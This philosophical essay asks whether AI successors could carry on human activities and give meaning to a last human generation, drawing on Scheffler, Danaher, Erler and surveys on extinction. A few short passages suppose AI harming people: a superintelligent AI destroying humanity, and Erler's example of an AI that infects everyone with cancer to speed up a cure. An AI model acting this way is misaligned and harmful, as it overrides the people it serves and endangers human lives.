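*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of two American samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143. Across the samples, 66 to 70 percent said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within the next hundred years, while 21 to 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The larger American sample ranked reducing extinction risk sixth of eight social priorities, below improving law and order.

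An earlier set of experiments came closer to the infertility scenario. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which step down was worse, the first or the second. Anyone mainly concerned about losing humanity's future should choose the second.

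Other participants considered variations of the same choice, including one in which the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The samples contained 1,251 British and 855 American participants in all. The table shows the share in each version who thought the final step was worse.

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
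| The catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but if any survive, humanity will have a long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

Replacing early deaths with sterilisation doubled the share in Britain. The American increase was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This gives Scheffler some support, because more people worried about humanity's future when no one had to die early. But even then, slightly more than half of the British participants and about seven in ten Americans thought that going from no sterilisation to 80 percent, which humanity could recover from, was a bigger step than going from 80 percent to everyone, which would end humanity.

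However, the sterilisation question doesn't completely separate humanity's future from harm to living people. If 80 percent of people became sterile, billions would lose the chance to have children, and participants may have been thinking of that loss. The effect of the reminder also fits Scheffler's suggestion that people take humanity's future for granted, since many more participants gave it weight after being reminded of it.

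The answers about an excellent future give some support to Johnston's claim that mere survival is not enough. But that version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may explain part of the increase. Schubert and colleagues also measured how bad people thought extinction would be, not which activities they would drop or keep. A teacher could think extinction was the worst thing that could happen and still want to teach her remaining pupils.

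### The Crow after the buffalo

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes how the Crow, a Native American people of the northern Great Plains, lived on after their way of life had ended. They had organised their lives around hunting buffalo and fighting neighbouring tribes. By the mid-1880s the buffalo were gone, the fighting had stopped and the Crow had moved to a reservation. Their chief Plenty Coups later told a biographer that his people's hearts fell to the ground when the buffalo went away, and that "after this nothing happened."

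Lear thinks this may describe more than depression. A Crow warrior won honour by counting coups, for instance by striking an armed enemy with a stick before harming him. Without battles, nobody could count coups or become a brave warrior by the Crow's standards. Even cooking a meal, which had once helped people prepare to hunt or fight, became only a way to feed them. The Crow also stopped performing their Sun Dance, a ceremony in which they had prayed for success in war.

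The Crow's experience is the best evidence for Scheffler's idea that everyday activities depend on a larger frame, since even an activity as immediate as cooking lost part of its meaning. But the Crow could still expect later generations. Their old activities became impossible at once because they had lost the buffalo, their freedom to fight and much of their independence. In an infertile world, by contrast, orchestras could still play and friends could still have dinner together for decades. Hunger, disease and pressure from the American government would also have demoralised the Crow even if their traditions had survived.

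The Crow went on raising children, took up farming and defended their claim to their land, and Plenty Coups urged the young to get an education. When he was a boy, the elders had interpreted one of his dreams as advice to learn from others, as the chickadee does. He trusted that the Crow could live well again, though no one could yet say what living well would mean. Lear calls this attitude "radical hope". Wolf could cite it as evidence that people can find new things worth doing after the old ones stop making sense. But Plenty Coups hoped for a good life for the Crow who would come after him, and a last generation would have no successors to hope for.

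## Would a world of AI heirs count as a continuing future?

In the footnote that closes his first lecture, Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman person suddenly appearing on earth just as human beings are about to disappear. He expects that this would console people somewhat, but less than human survival would. He admits, though, that how people would really react is an empirical question that is extremely hard to answer.

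Scheffler says that how much the newcomers would console us would depend partly on how their history related to ours. In that respect AI heirs would have an advantage over this species, which appears out of nowhere. Human beings would have built the AI heirs, probably using an enormous record of human writing, and might have lived alongside them for decades.

### Feeling at home in the future

Scheffler doubts that a new species would be as good as humanity partly because people might lose their "personalized relation to the future", the sense that they would still be at home in the world after their deaths. Most people get this from friends and relatives who will probably outlive them, because they can imagine resuming those relationships. He thinks people even find some comfort in the prospect that death will tear them away from others, since it means the others will still be there.

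Nobody could have friends in a species that had only just appeared, but people might know their AI heirs quite well. A geologist who had worked for fifteen years with an AI system that would outlast her could picture herself coming back after her death and asking what it had found out since. But Scheffler's account also requires survivors to remember the dead person, care about her and value their relationship with her. If the system kept a perfect record of their conversations but valued nothing, it would be more like her old notebooks than like a colleague. If it did value their work together, it is hard to see why its not being human would stop her from feeling at home with it.

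Friends die too, and few people expect their great-great-grandchildren to remember them, so over longer periods a personalised relation to the future depends on groups. People would therefore have to regard AI heirs as members of their own community, not just acquaintances. Some might do so if the heirs spoke their language and knew their history. Others would probably see them as strangers who came later. Scheffler's doubt is about how people would see their successors, so it could be right about one generation and wrong about the next.

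His remark about caregiver robots does not bear on this question, although it is easy to read it that way. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, asks how far people could get from "humanity" and still find a collective afterlife consoling. She then notes that Scheffler imagines caregiver robots and does not think they would suffice. But the robots belong to his reply about self-interest, where their only job is to nurse the last human beings. He does not suppose that they value anything, or that they carry on any human activity after their last patient dies. (He adds in a footnote that he had thought they were pure science fiction until he learned that companies were already developing robot nurses.)

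### From human beings to human-like beings

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that AI heirs could give people a collective afterlife, and perhaps a better one than human successors could. His argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in people's present lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives their lives value and meaning.
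3. So they have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely than having biological offspring to ensure a collective afterlife of the kind that sustains meaning.
5. So people have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher's model for artificial offspring is Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Such offspring need not have parents or go through a childhood. Danaher claims only that people have a reason to create them, and he accepts that other reasons might outweigh it. His argument is that creating them would give more meaning to the lives of people living now, not that the future would contain more good.

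Danaher takes the first premise from Scheffler but redefines the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings", on earth or elsewhere in the universe, in conditions roughly like ours. Such beings perceive the world much as people do, care about similar issues and pursue similar plans. He defends the change with the infertility scenario, in which people despair even though nobody they love will die early. He infers that they aren't missing a family connection, and finds it more plausible that they miss future lives like their own than that they miss future members of *Homo sapiens*.

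The infertility scenario removes both future human beings and future persons of any kind, so we cannot tell which loss causes people's despair. Scheffler's footnote separates the two by imagining a future with persons but no human beings, and he feels that something would still be missing. Danaher admits that his argument is unlikely to persuade readers who do not share the usual reactions to Scheffler's scenarios. It also requires readers to react to the footnote differently from Scheffler.

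Evolution provides a better argument for the new definition. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagines that environmental damage changes our descendants so much that biologists rightly classify them as a new species. They still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve our technology. He suspects that at least some people who write about extinction would not count this as our extinction. If they are right, successors do not have to be members of *Homo sapiens*. They might still have to be our biological descendants, which AI heirs would not be.

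Some philosophers would insist on human bodies. Sauchelli reports that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because it may matter to people that human bodies go on achieving things. He is not persuaded, because he thinks this kinship could guide people's choices only if there were a good reason for it to matter. His demand seems too strict for the attitudinal thesis, which is only about what people care about. A mother does not need an argument to care more about her own son than about an equally charming stranger. But the demand is fair for the evaluative thesis, because someone who claims that a poem will be worth less if its later readers have metal bodies should be able to say why.

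Blumenthal-Barby takes a position between Scheffler's and Danaher's. She sets out three views about what later beings must be like for a collective afterlife to matter: they must be human, they must value similar things to us, or they must recognise our existence, reasons, values and contributions. She rejects the first and defends the other two. She also thinks the collective afterlife matters less as a condition of value than as a help in coming to terms with death and seeing our lives as meaningful. This helps explain why she would want later beings to know about us.

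Danaher's definition needs something like Blumenthal-Barby's recognition requirement. Without it, human-like aliens in a distant galaxy would count as our collective afterlife, even if they had never heard of us. If astronomers discovered such aliens, the definition would imply that our collective afterlife could survive doomsday without anyone building artificial offspring. Anyone who found Kauppinen's Reset Event demoralising would reject this, because the people who live after that catastrophe inherit nothing from us. AI heirs could do much better than the aliens, since they could learn about us from what we wrote. But knowledge of us would not be enough, because a historian can know everything about a cult and despise its values. This is presumably why Blumenthal-Barby also asks for similar values.

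### Would AI heirs be a safer bet?

Danaher defends his fourth premise partly by pointing out that humans are fragile. They need food, water, oxygen and a narrow range of temperatures, and they don't live long enough to travel between the stars. The sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable. Artificial beings could survive radiation and very long journeys, so they could carry on human projects in other solar systems. Danaher is not sure that a finite future makes present lives less meaningful, but because some philosophers think it does, he recommends hedging in case they are right.

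He also expects artificial offspring to pursue science, art and moral improvement more reliably than our descendants would. They could have somewhat better minds, tire less easily and suffer less from weakness of will. He wants their abilities to be at most slightly beyond the human range, because beings drastically different from us might stop caring about our projects.

Danaher also thinks artificial offspring would avoid some of the moral problems of having children. No woman would have to go through pregnancy, and no child would inherit a painful disease. A warning system could protect the new beings from injury without causing them pain. He suggests hedging, too, against the philosopher David Benatar's view that coming into existence is always a serious harm. But if Benatar were right, the safest choice might be to create nobody. Danaher can reply only that artificial lives could contain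 fewer harms than human ones.

The fourth premise is stronger than his conclusion requires. People would have some reason to create AI heirs even if AI heirs were less likely to last than human beings, provided that having both made it more likely that someone would be there. To take invented figures, suppose that humanity has a 90 percent chance of lasting another thousand years and AI heirs would have a 50 percent chance. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of them lasts is 95 percent:

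1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95

However, building AI heirs might also endanger humanity. If it reduced humanity's own chance from 90 to 80 percent, the combined chance would be back at 90 percent and the project would gain nothing. A larger reduction would make things worse. Even this calculation is too optimistic, because the two fates would not be independent. If AI systems destroyed humanity, they would probably not be the considerate, human-like beings Danaher wants, so both kinds of successor would tend to fail together.

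Danaher acknowledges that intelligent robots might threaten humanity's existence. He answers that people should proceed carefully and gradually, and that humanity already has a biological route to the future while it works on an artificial one. He also considers the objection that the money for this project would be better spent relieving present suffering, and replies that people already waste money on weapons and social media apps. That reply is weak, since existing waste is no reason to choose this project over a better one. But he only needs to show that people have some reason to pursue the project.

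Danaher gives two reasons for building robots instead of improving human beings. He thinks a sufficiently enhanced human would in effect be artificial, and that altering a human body is risky for the person because nobody fully understands how the body works. He also considers the objection that people might treat manufactured beings as servants, or that superior robots might look down on people. He points out that nobody treats children born after fertility treatment as an inferior class and that attitudes to disability have improved, but he still counts inequality as a possible reason against the project.

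The hardest objection for Danaher is that human values depend on human weakness. Some philosophers think that bodies shape what we care about, and Scheffler argues in his third lecture that many of our values make sense only for creatures who can be hurt. Danaher replies that robots could have bodies too, and that the desire for knowledge or art does not seem to depend on hunger or disease. Robots would still be vulnerable to accidents, violence and power failures.

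He then repeats the doomsday scenario with robots. In this version, the whole next generation will be artificial, with hopes much like ours, and a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them all out thirty days after your death. He expects this to cause about as much despair as the original, and concludes that people could be "equally invested" in artificial successors.

Danaher's meteor case shows less than he thinks, because once the next generation is entirely artificial, people would be dismayed to lose the only successors they have. A shipwrecked sailor would be as desperate to keep his raft as he had been to keep his ship, but he would not think the raft was as good. To find out whether artificial successors are as good as human ones, Danaher would have to ask how people felt when they first learned that the next generation would be artificial. If they were already grieving then, before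 they heard about the meteor, Scheffler would be right that something was missing.

### Leaving traces

Altshuler has a more self-interested explanation of why successors matter. He thinks people care about the collective afterlife largely because it lets them partly survive their own deaths. Most people want to leave traces, which the philosopher Robert Nozick said could range from tombstones and other people's memories to children and masterpieces, though hair and nail clippings would not count. Nozick thought people also want others to know whose traces they are. Altshuler thinks it matters more that a trace expresses who the person was, since people seem to care more about having descendants than about everyone knowing whose descendants they are.

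Altshuler uses Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity to explain how a trace could amount to survival. Parfit held that a person's survival consists only of connections between mental states, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Death breaks the most direct of these connections but not all of them. Later people may still remember the person who died, think thoughts that hers influenced or act on her advice. For Altshuler, survival is therefore a matter of degree, and a book or a painting can help someone survive a little if it gives other people new experiences. He knows that many philosophers reject this theory. If they are right, the hope of surviving in this way is irrational, but it could still explain why people care about the future.

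As Altshuler says, this sort of afterlife does not obviously have to be human. He suggests that people in the infertile world might work harder to protect other animals, such as the African rhinoceros, because those species could outlive humanity. The animals would not remember anyone or respond to what was individual about a person's experiences, so people would not survive even partly through them. He still calls them "the next best thing to an afterlife".

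AI heirs could be a much better audience for traces than rhinoceroses would be. They could read a dead woman's letters, work out what sort of person she was and disagree with her opinions. They might also carry traces of her because engineers had trained them on her writing. But her words would be a tiny part of the training material, and their effect would be mixed with that of millions of other people's words, so a trace of this kind would hardly express who she was.

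Altshuler's account also requires successors to have experiences. He discusses a theory of time on which the past is as real as the present, so everyone's life exists eternally. He finds this unsatisfying because no being who lives in time could read this permanent trace of a life. An archive that only unconscious machines consulted might be unsatisfying for a similar reason. The machines would process the letters, but nobody would experience anything as a result.

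### Successors who are not conscious

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) think that human extinction would be tragic, and they proposed AI successors as a fallback in case runaway climate change, a pandemic or some other disaster causes it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already suggested that replacement by machines could be desirable. According to the philosopher Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that their AI successors might not be conscious, and so might have no subjective experience.

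Erler first asks whether preparing AI successors as insurance against extinction is worthwhile, since the money and effort might do more good if people used them to prevent extinction. He grants that it could be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case, but this plan may not work in every disaster. For example, a superintelligent AI that destroyed humanity might also stop people's chosen successors from taking over. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might be ready in time to resist it. Erler replies that people who could build such a powerful and friendly network would already have solved the problem of AI safety, and could use the network to save humanity.

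Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the destructive AI might be a tolerable successor. Erler doubts it, because a system designed purely as a tool would probably lack the qualities people would want in an heir. He gives the example of an AI that infects everyone with cancer to find a cure as quickly as possible. It would be continuing cancer research in a sense, but not in a way that today's researchers would welcome.

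If the fallback worked, how good would the resulting world be? Erler considers the suggestion that people could survive as unconscious machines. Many philosophers think a person continues to exist as long as there is a strong enough chain of connections between her beliefs, desires, memories and other mental states. If a machine without experiences could have such states, it could be the same person. Life in that form might even be good for her, if knowledge, achievement and relationships are good for people regardless of what they feel. Erler doubts these assumptions. Even if they are true, he thinks few people would want to live extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of what they were doing, even if they could play the piano brilliantly.

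The sleepwalker example is about what would be good for a person herself, so it does not directly show what her successors must be like. She might refuse to spend thirty years sleepwalking and still be glad if an unconscious machine completed her proof. Erler also gives a more relevant example, a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that make continual progress in science and culture with no conscious being there to notice. He doubts that such a world would have much value. Some people might still want their work to continue there, but only if they wanted something from their successors that does not require conscious experience.

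Erler concludes that we would have much stronger reasons to create successors who were conscious and had inherited our better qualities. Danaher agrees that sentience is probably valuable in future generations, but he is less worried about whether artificial beings would have it. He says we can never know for certain that another person is conscious and have to infer it from their behavior. If artificial offspring behaved like sentient beings, he thinks we should worry no more about whether they were conscious than about whether all future people will secretly be unconscious.

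The two cases are less similar than he suggests. Other people have brains like ours and came into existence the same way we did, so we have evidence besides their behaviour that they have feelings. An AI system that had learned from human descriptions of joy and pain might talk about them convincingly whether or not it felt anything.

If the last generation wrongly believed that its AI successors would be conscious, it would be in much the same position as someone who had taken Scheffler's drug. People would go on valuing their work, but if the evaluative thesis is true and only conscious successors count, the work would not have the value they thought it had. Danaher says his argument is mainly about how confident people can reasonably be in the future. But he prefers the version of Scheffler's thesis on which a collective afterlife must actually exist, and on that version it is not enough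 for AIs to behave convincingly as if they were conscious.

Survey evidence suggests that many people give feelings more moral weight than intelligence. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 767 members of the public how much various capacities contribute to a being's deserving moral consideration. Forty-four percent answered "a great deal" for emotions, compared with 25 percent for intelligence. This supports Erler's view only indirectly, because respondents were judging what a being deserves for its own sake, and a being could deserve kindness without being a satisfactory replacement for humanity.

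Expecting AI to replace humanity is also different from accepting it as a successor. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 53 percent of Americans think this outcome is somewhat or very likely. The figure does not measure how they would feel about the AI systems left behind, though presumably few of them share the hopes of the "AI successionists" in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). A survey could test Scheffler's guess more directly by describing the infertile world to one group and the same world with AI heirs to another, then asking both groups which of their present activities they would keep up.

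### What AI heirs would have to be like

Some people might accept AI heirs as a continuation of humanity only if the heirs could be "some of us". Sauchelli shows that whether they could be depends on what we are. Animalists hold that each of us is a living human organism. They could extend "us" to related biological species, but not to a digital system. On psychological theories, each of us is a mind, which persists through things like memory, intention, character and perhaps consciousness. An AI with the right kind of mind could then be one of us, unless such minds can exist only in biological brains.

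Shiffrin's example of a rational species that understands our values suggests that heirs could console us without being one of us. The table therefore includes views on which heirs would count as one of us and views on which would console us.

| View | What AI heirs would have to be like | Could a digital system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheffler | Persons with a history related to ours, among whom we could imagine ourselves at home | Perhaps, but probably only as second best |
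| Danaher | Similar to human beings in how they perceive the world, what they care about and how they behave | Yes, and it might be better than a human successor |
| Blumenthal-Barby | Creatures that value similar things and recognise our existence, reasons, values and contributions | Yes, if it can value and recognise things |
| Altshuler | Beings whose experiences include responses to the traces we leave as individuals | Only if it has experiences |
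| Erler | Conscious beings that inherit our better qualities | Only if it is conscious |
| Finneron-Burns | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | No |
| Animalism | Living organisms of the human species, or of a related one | No |
| Psychological theories | Minds with the features that make us who we are | Yes, unless such minds need biological brains |

Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least of the current kinds, can be some of us, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have our sort of consciousness. He adds that they might deserve moral consideration anyway, as many animals do. Engineers could try to give AI heirs human values and thorough knowledge of human history, which would largely satisfy Danaher and Blumenthal-Barby. To satisfy Altshuler or Erler, engineers would also have to give the heirs experiences, and the last human generation would need some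 way to tell whether the heirs had them.

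## Which activities that need a future could AI heirs carry on?

Even if AI heirs would count as a continuing future, at least for some people, they might carry on some activities much better than others, because activities need different things from whoever comes later. For example, a half-built bridge needs builders, a poem needs readers, and a choir needs singers.

### Four things a successor can do

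Later beings can play four successor roles for a present activity. They can complete it by doing the work that remains. They can benefit from it, if it makes their lives go better. They can receive it as an audience, by reading, hearing or understanding what someone made. Or they can take part in the same practice. This classification is this reference's own, though it draws on Scheffler's list of threatened activities and Kauppinen's list of ways to make a difference to later people.

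A cook who dies with her cookbook unfinished might need all four. An editor could complete the book, a family could benefit from better dinners, a reader could enjoy it without cooking from it, and a young cook could take part by inventing recipes in the same style. One person could do all of this, or four people who never met could each do one part.

The table applies the roles to nine activities in a scenario where humanity has died out through infertility, the earth is intact, and very capable AI heirs try to carry on what people were doing.

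| Activity | Roles its value mainly needs | Could AI heirs fill them? |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer | Completing and benefiting | They could find the cure, but they could not be the patients |
| Earthquake-safe building | Benefiting | Partly, since they would need safe buildings for their own hardware |
| An open problem in mathematics | Completing, and for many mathematicians receiving | They could solve it; whether they could understand it depends on their minds |
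| A history of a war | Completing and receiving | They could finish the research; whether they could be good readers depends on their minds |
| A novel | Receiving | Only if they could appreciate it |
| A religious tradition | Taking part | That depends on their minds and on the tradition's rules |
| A nation's survival | Taking part and benefiting | They could keep its language and records, but probably not the nation |
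| Nature conservation | Completing and benefiting | Yes, because they could do the work and wild animals would benefit |
| Raising children | Benefiting and taking part | Not for human children; for artificial children, it depends on the children's minds |

### A cure without patients

A cancer researcher needs others to continue her work and patients to benefit from it. AI heirs might continue the work very well, since they could go on testing drugs for centuries, but they would have no human patients to treat. Unless the researcher was mainly interested in the puzzle, she would probably feel that her work had lost its point, even if she was certain the heirs would find a cure.

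Danaher hopes that future generations will benefit from people's projects as well as continue them. In medicine, his artificial offspring could only continue them. He recommends such offspring partly because they would be free from human diseases. That robustness would make them reliable researchers, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer. When he explains the doomsday scenario, Danaher says that finding a cure would lose some of its meaning if, after his death, "no one would have need for my cure".

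He could reply that the researcher wanted a world without cancer. She would be delighted if a cheap vaccine made her drug unnecessary next year. But the vaccine would keep people alive who would otherwise have died. In the world of AI heirs, nobody has cancer because no humans are left, and an asteroid that killed everyone would end cancer deaths in the same way.

A rough way to value her research is to multiply the chance of success by the number of people the cure would help. If a million people will need it and AI systems raise the chance of success from 10 to 90 percent, the expected number cured rises from 100,000 to 900,000. If nobody will need it, the expected number is zero whatever the chance of success.

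AI systems could still rescue much of the project before humanity died out. The youngest people in the infertile world might live for another eighty or ninety years, so a cure within ten years would help many of them. That would partly answer Scheffler's worry that success may be a long way off. However, the systems would be helping as colleagues of living scientists, and it would make no difference to the patients whether the systems kept running after the last patient died.

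A few parts of cancer research would keep some value even after humans were gone, though most cancer researchers would probably find this a small consolation. AI heirs could treat dogs with cancer. They could also work out exactly how a healthy cell becomes cancerous, which may be worth knowing even if no one is ill.

The work of the engineer who makes buildings safe against earthquakes would fare somewhat better. AI heirs would run on hardware kept in buildings, which an earthquake could destroy. Her methods would stay useful, although the block of flats she had reinforced would stand empty. It is less clear whether anyone would benefit. If things can go well or badly for the heirs themselves, her methods would protect them much as they now protect tenants. If the heirs have no interests of their own, a safe building would matter only because of something else inside it, such as the last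 copies of people's letters.

Nature conservation, by contrast, has beneficiaries that would outlive humanity. Rats that people brought to remote islands eat seabird eggs, and AI heirs could continue to keep the rats away. The birds would benefit whether or not the heirs cared about them. Many other species would need no help once people had stopped hunting them and clearing their forests, so the heirs would be needed less here than conservationists might suppose.

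Even this case has limits. If someone protects a valley so that walkers can enjoy it, the heirs could not serve that purpose once there were no walkers. The heirs would also need land and electricity, and if they used as much as people do now, the animals might be no better off. In the doomsday scenario, the asteroid would destroy the birds and the islands too.

### A proof without beneficiaries

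A mathematical proof can be worth having even if it makes nobody's life better. Suppose the mathematician who loved prime numbers dies without proving her conjecture, and an AI system proves it a century after the last human dies. The proof still answers the question she wanted answered. The cancer case is different because no patients are left to benefit. So even if AI heirs could finish every project people left behind, they would preserve the point of only some of them.

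AI systems can already complete some mathematics that people began. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published in September by the research group Epoch AI, reports a test of five models on 68 hard, unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, and by the end of that month Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), only about 42 percent of the manuscripts' main results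 came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after experts found an error. Even when a proof passes Lean's checks, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge spent about six weeks on the proof with Anthropic's model, Claude, and steered the search towards certain approaches. AI heirs would have no human to steer them,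 though OpenAI's model may have needed less guidance. Several mathematicians suspect that it chose some of its own problems, but Infobae says OpenAI did not respond when a magazine asked.

An AI system can answer a question that someone worked on without quite completing her work. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so an AI system seems to have finished something a person started. The Riemann proof may be different. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had found many familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, but his first impression was that this one works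 in a completely different way. If he is right, someone who spent forty years on the Riemann hypothesis may have had her question answered without contributing to the answer.

None of these results shows that an AI system values or appreciates mathematics. Valuing, in Scheffler's sense, includes having emotions about a thing. Lean checks only the proof, so it would accept a proof whether or not the system that wrote it had feelings about prime numbers. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), Alpöge says that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" near the finish line, which shows how impressed he was but not whether Claude enjoyed the work.

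### What an audience has to be able to do

How much an AI system's proof would satisfy a mathematician depends on why she wanted one. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long, and Techno-Science reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments. A mathematician who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the computer check, but one who wanted people to see why it is true needs successors to understand the proof as well as to complete it.

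Writing a proof out in words does not guarantee this. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. OpenAI also published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. A reader could therefore understand the paper and still not know how the checked proof works.

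Some human mathematicians are already turning the Riemann proof into shorter explanations. AI heirs would have to do this for themselves. If they could explain a proof to each other, apply its ideas to new problems and notice when an explanation left something out, many mathematicians would probably say that the heirs understood it. Others would say that understanding also involves the experience of seeing why something is true. Heirs without consciousness may be enough for mathematicians who want only a growing body of explanations, but not for those who want their successors to have that experience.

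A history of a war depends more on its readers. AI heirs could complete much of the research by comparing every surviving letter, map and casualty list, though they could not interview veterans, so a historian in the infertile world should do that while she can. But the historian also has to decide what is worth explaining, such as why one regiment deserted and another held its ground, and she decides partly by thinking about what readers would want to know. If AI heirs found no question more interesting than any other, they could store her book but would not be much of an audience for it.

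AI heirs could be good readers of history without being human. Some people today care a great deal about how the Hittite empire fell, though none of them are Hittites. If the heirs were curious about human beings, a historian of a Bulgarian war might find them as satisfactory as most of her current readers. She would lose more if she were writing to help Bulgarians remember their own dead. The heirs could know every soldier's name, but they would be remembering other people's dead unless they had come to regard Bulgaria's past as their own.

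A novelist does not usually need anyone else to finish her work. When Charles Dickens died in 1870, he left *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* unfinished, and other writers have since written endings for it. These can be enjoyable, but they do not tell readers how Dickens would have ended it. AI heirs might write a more convincing ending than anyone has so far, but it would still be their own work.

A novelist needs readers, and an AI system can do part of what a reader does. It can follow the plot, notice that a storm in the third chapter foreshadows a death in the ninth, and compare the book with a thousand others. A writer who mainly wants critics to see how well she constructed the book might settle for that. But suppose she wrote it after her brother died, hoping to move readers or comfort someone who had lost a brother too. If the heirs feel nothing, they could describe the book's sadness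 perfectly, but the book would not move or comfort them.

If the heirs do have feelings, those feelings need not match the novelist's. Readers without children can be moved by a novel about a mother because they draw on their own losses and fears. AI heirs who could lose things they cared about might do the same, even if they had never lost anything like a brother. Heirs who could copy themselves and restore anything they lost might feel little when reading most human novels.

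### Who can take part

A tradition's rules often determine who can take part in it. In Judaism, certain prayers require a quorum of ten adult Jews. Ten robots that recited the prayers perfectly would not make up the quorum unless the community first decided that robots could be Jews. Even robots with rich inner lives might not qualify. Before they died, the living members of a tradition would therefore have to settle part of the question of whether AIs could carry it on, and they might well disagree.

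Some religious acts seem to need less from whoever performs them. Tibetan Buddhists build prayer wheels that hold written mantras, and streams turn some of the wheels. AI heirs could easily keep the wheels turning. But Buddhists turn them for the benefit of living beings, so the practice also needs someone to benefit. And few Buddhists would think their tradition had survived if only the wheels were left. They would want successors who tried to become more compassionate, which only a being with values could do.

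Many believers also expect God to look after what matters most, so they may not need a successor on earth. For a secular member of a tradition, such as someone who keeps the festivals because her grandparents did, AI heirs could carry on the tradition only if they celebrated the festivals and cared about doing so. Copying the recipes and songs into an archive would only preserve a record of what people used to do.

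Different parts of a nation need different successors to survive, and language is the easiest part to pass on. Enthusiasts on the Isle of Man revived Manx using recordings of its last native speakers, and some children there now speak it. AI heirs could draw on far more material to keep a language in use. A woman who spent her life compiling a Welsh dictionary might be glad to think of them arguing in Welsh about the meaning of a word.

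But someone who works for the survival of a people generally wants those people to live, and to live well, and AI heirs could not do that for them. A patriot who thinks of the nation as a set of laws and institutions might accept AI citizens if parliament had given them the vote. One who thinks of it as families living safely on their own land would not accept them, even if they were conscious and loyal to the constitution, because she wants a particular group of human beings to continue.

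Parenthood poses a similar difficulty. In an infertile world there are no more babies to bring up, and AI systems that take over after humanity has gone would come too late for anyone who wanted to be a parent. (If they could grow human babies from stored embryos, humanity would not have ended.) That person would need an artificial child during their own lifetime. Danaher describes an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android Data builds himself a daughter, Lal, and grows close to her. When a design fault kills her, he copies her memories into his own brain so that part of her can live on.

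Danaher notes that the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift see a child's vulnerability and dependence as central to what is good about being a parent. He replies that artificial offspring might also start out vulnerable and dependent, though they need not. Offspring without a childhood might be enough for a collective afterlife, but not for someone who wants to teach a child to read, because a fully educated android would already know how. An artificial child that had to learn could offer her much more, provided that its life could go well or badly. If it only behaved like a child, her care could not benefit it.

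### How much of a mind each role requires

A capable enough AI system can complete work such as proving a theorem, finishing a dictionary or keeping rats off an island without feeling anything. Of the needs that activities have for a future, AI heirs are best placed to meet the need for someone to finish the work, and recent results in mathematics give some reason to think that they could do so in at least one difficult field. But finishing the work preserves the point of an activity only when the result is valuable without a new audience, or when somebody else, such as the island's seabirds, is there to benefit.

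Receiving work and taking part in a practice can require experiences and values, and nobody yet knows whether AI systems could have them. A novel meant to comfort people needs readers who can feel comfort, while a proof might need only readers who can explain and use it. A tradition needs participants who value what they are doing. If AI heirs turned out to have experiences and values, they could supply much of what novelists, historians and mathematicians hope for from the future. If not, they could still keep the work in order, but it would have no readers who could experience or value it.

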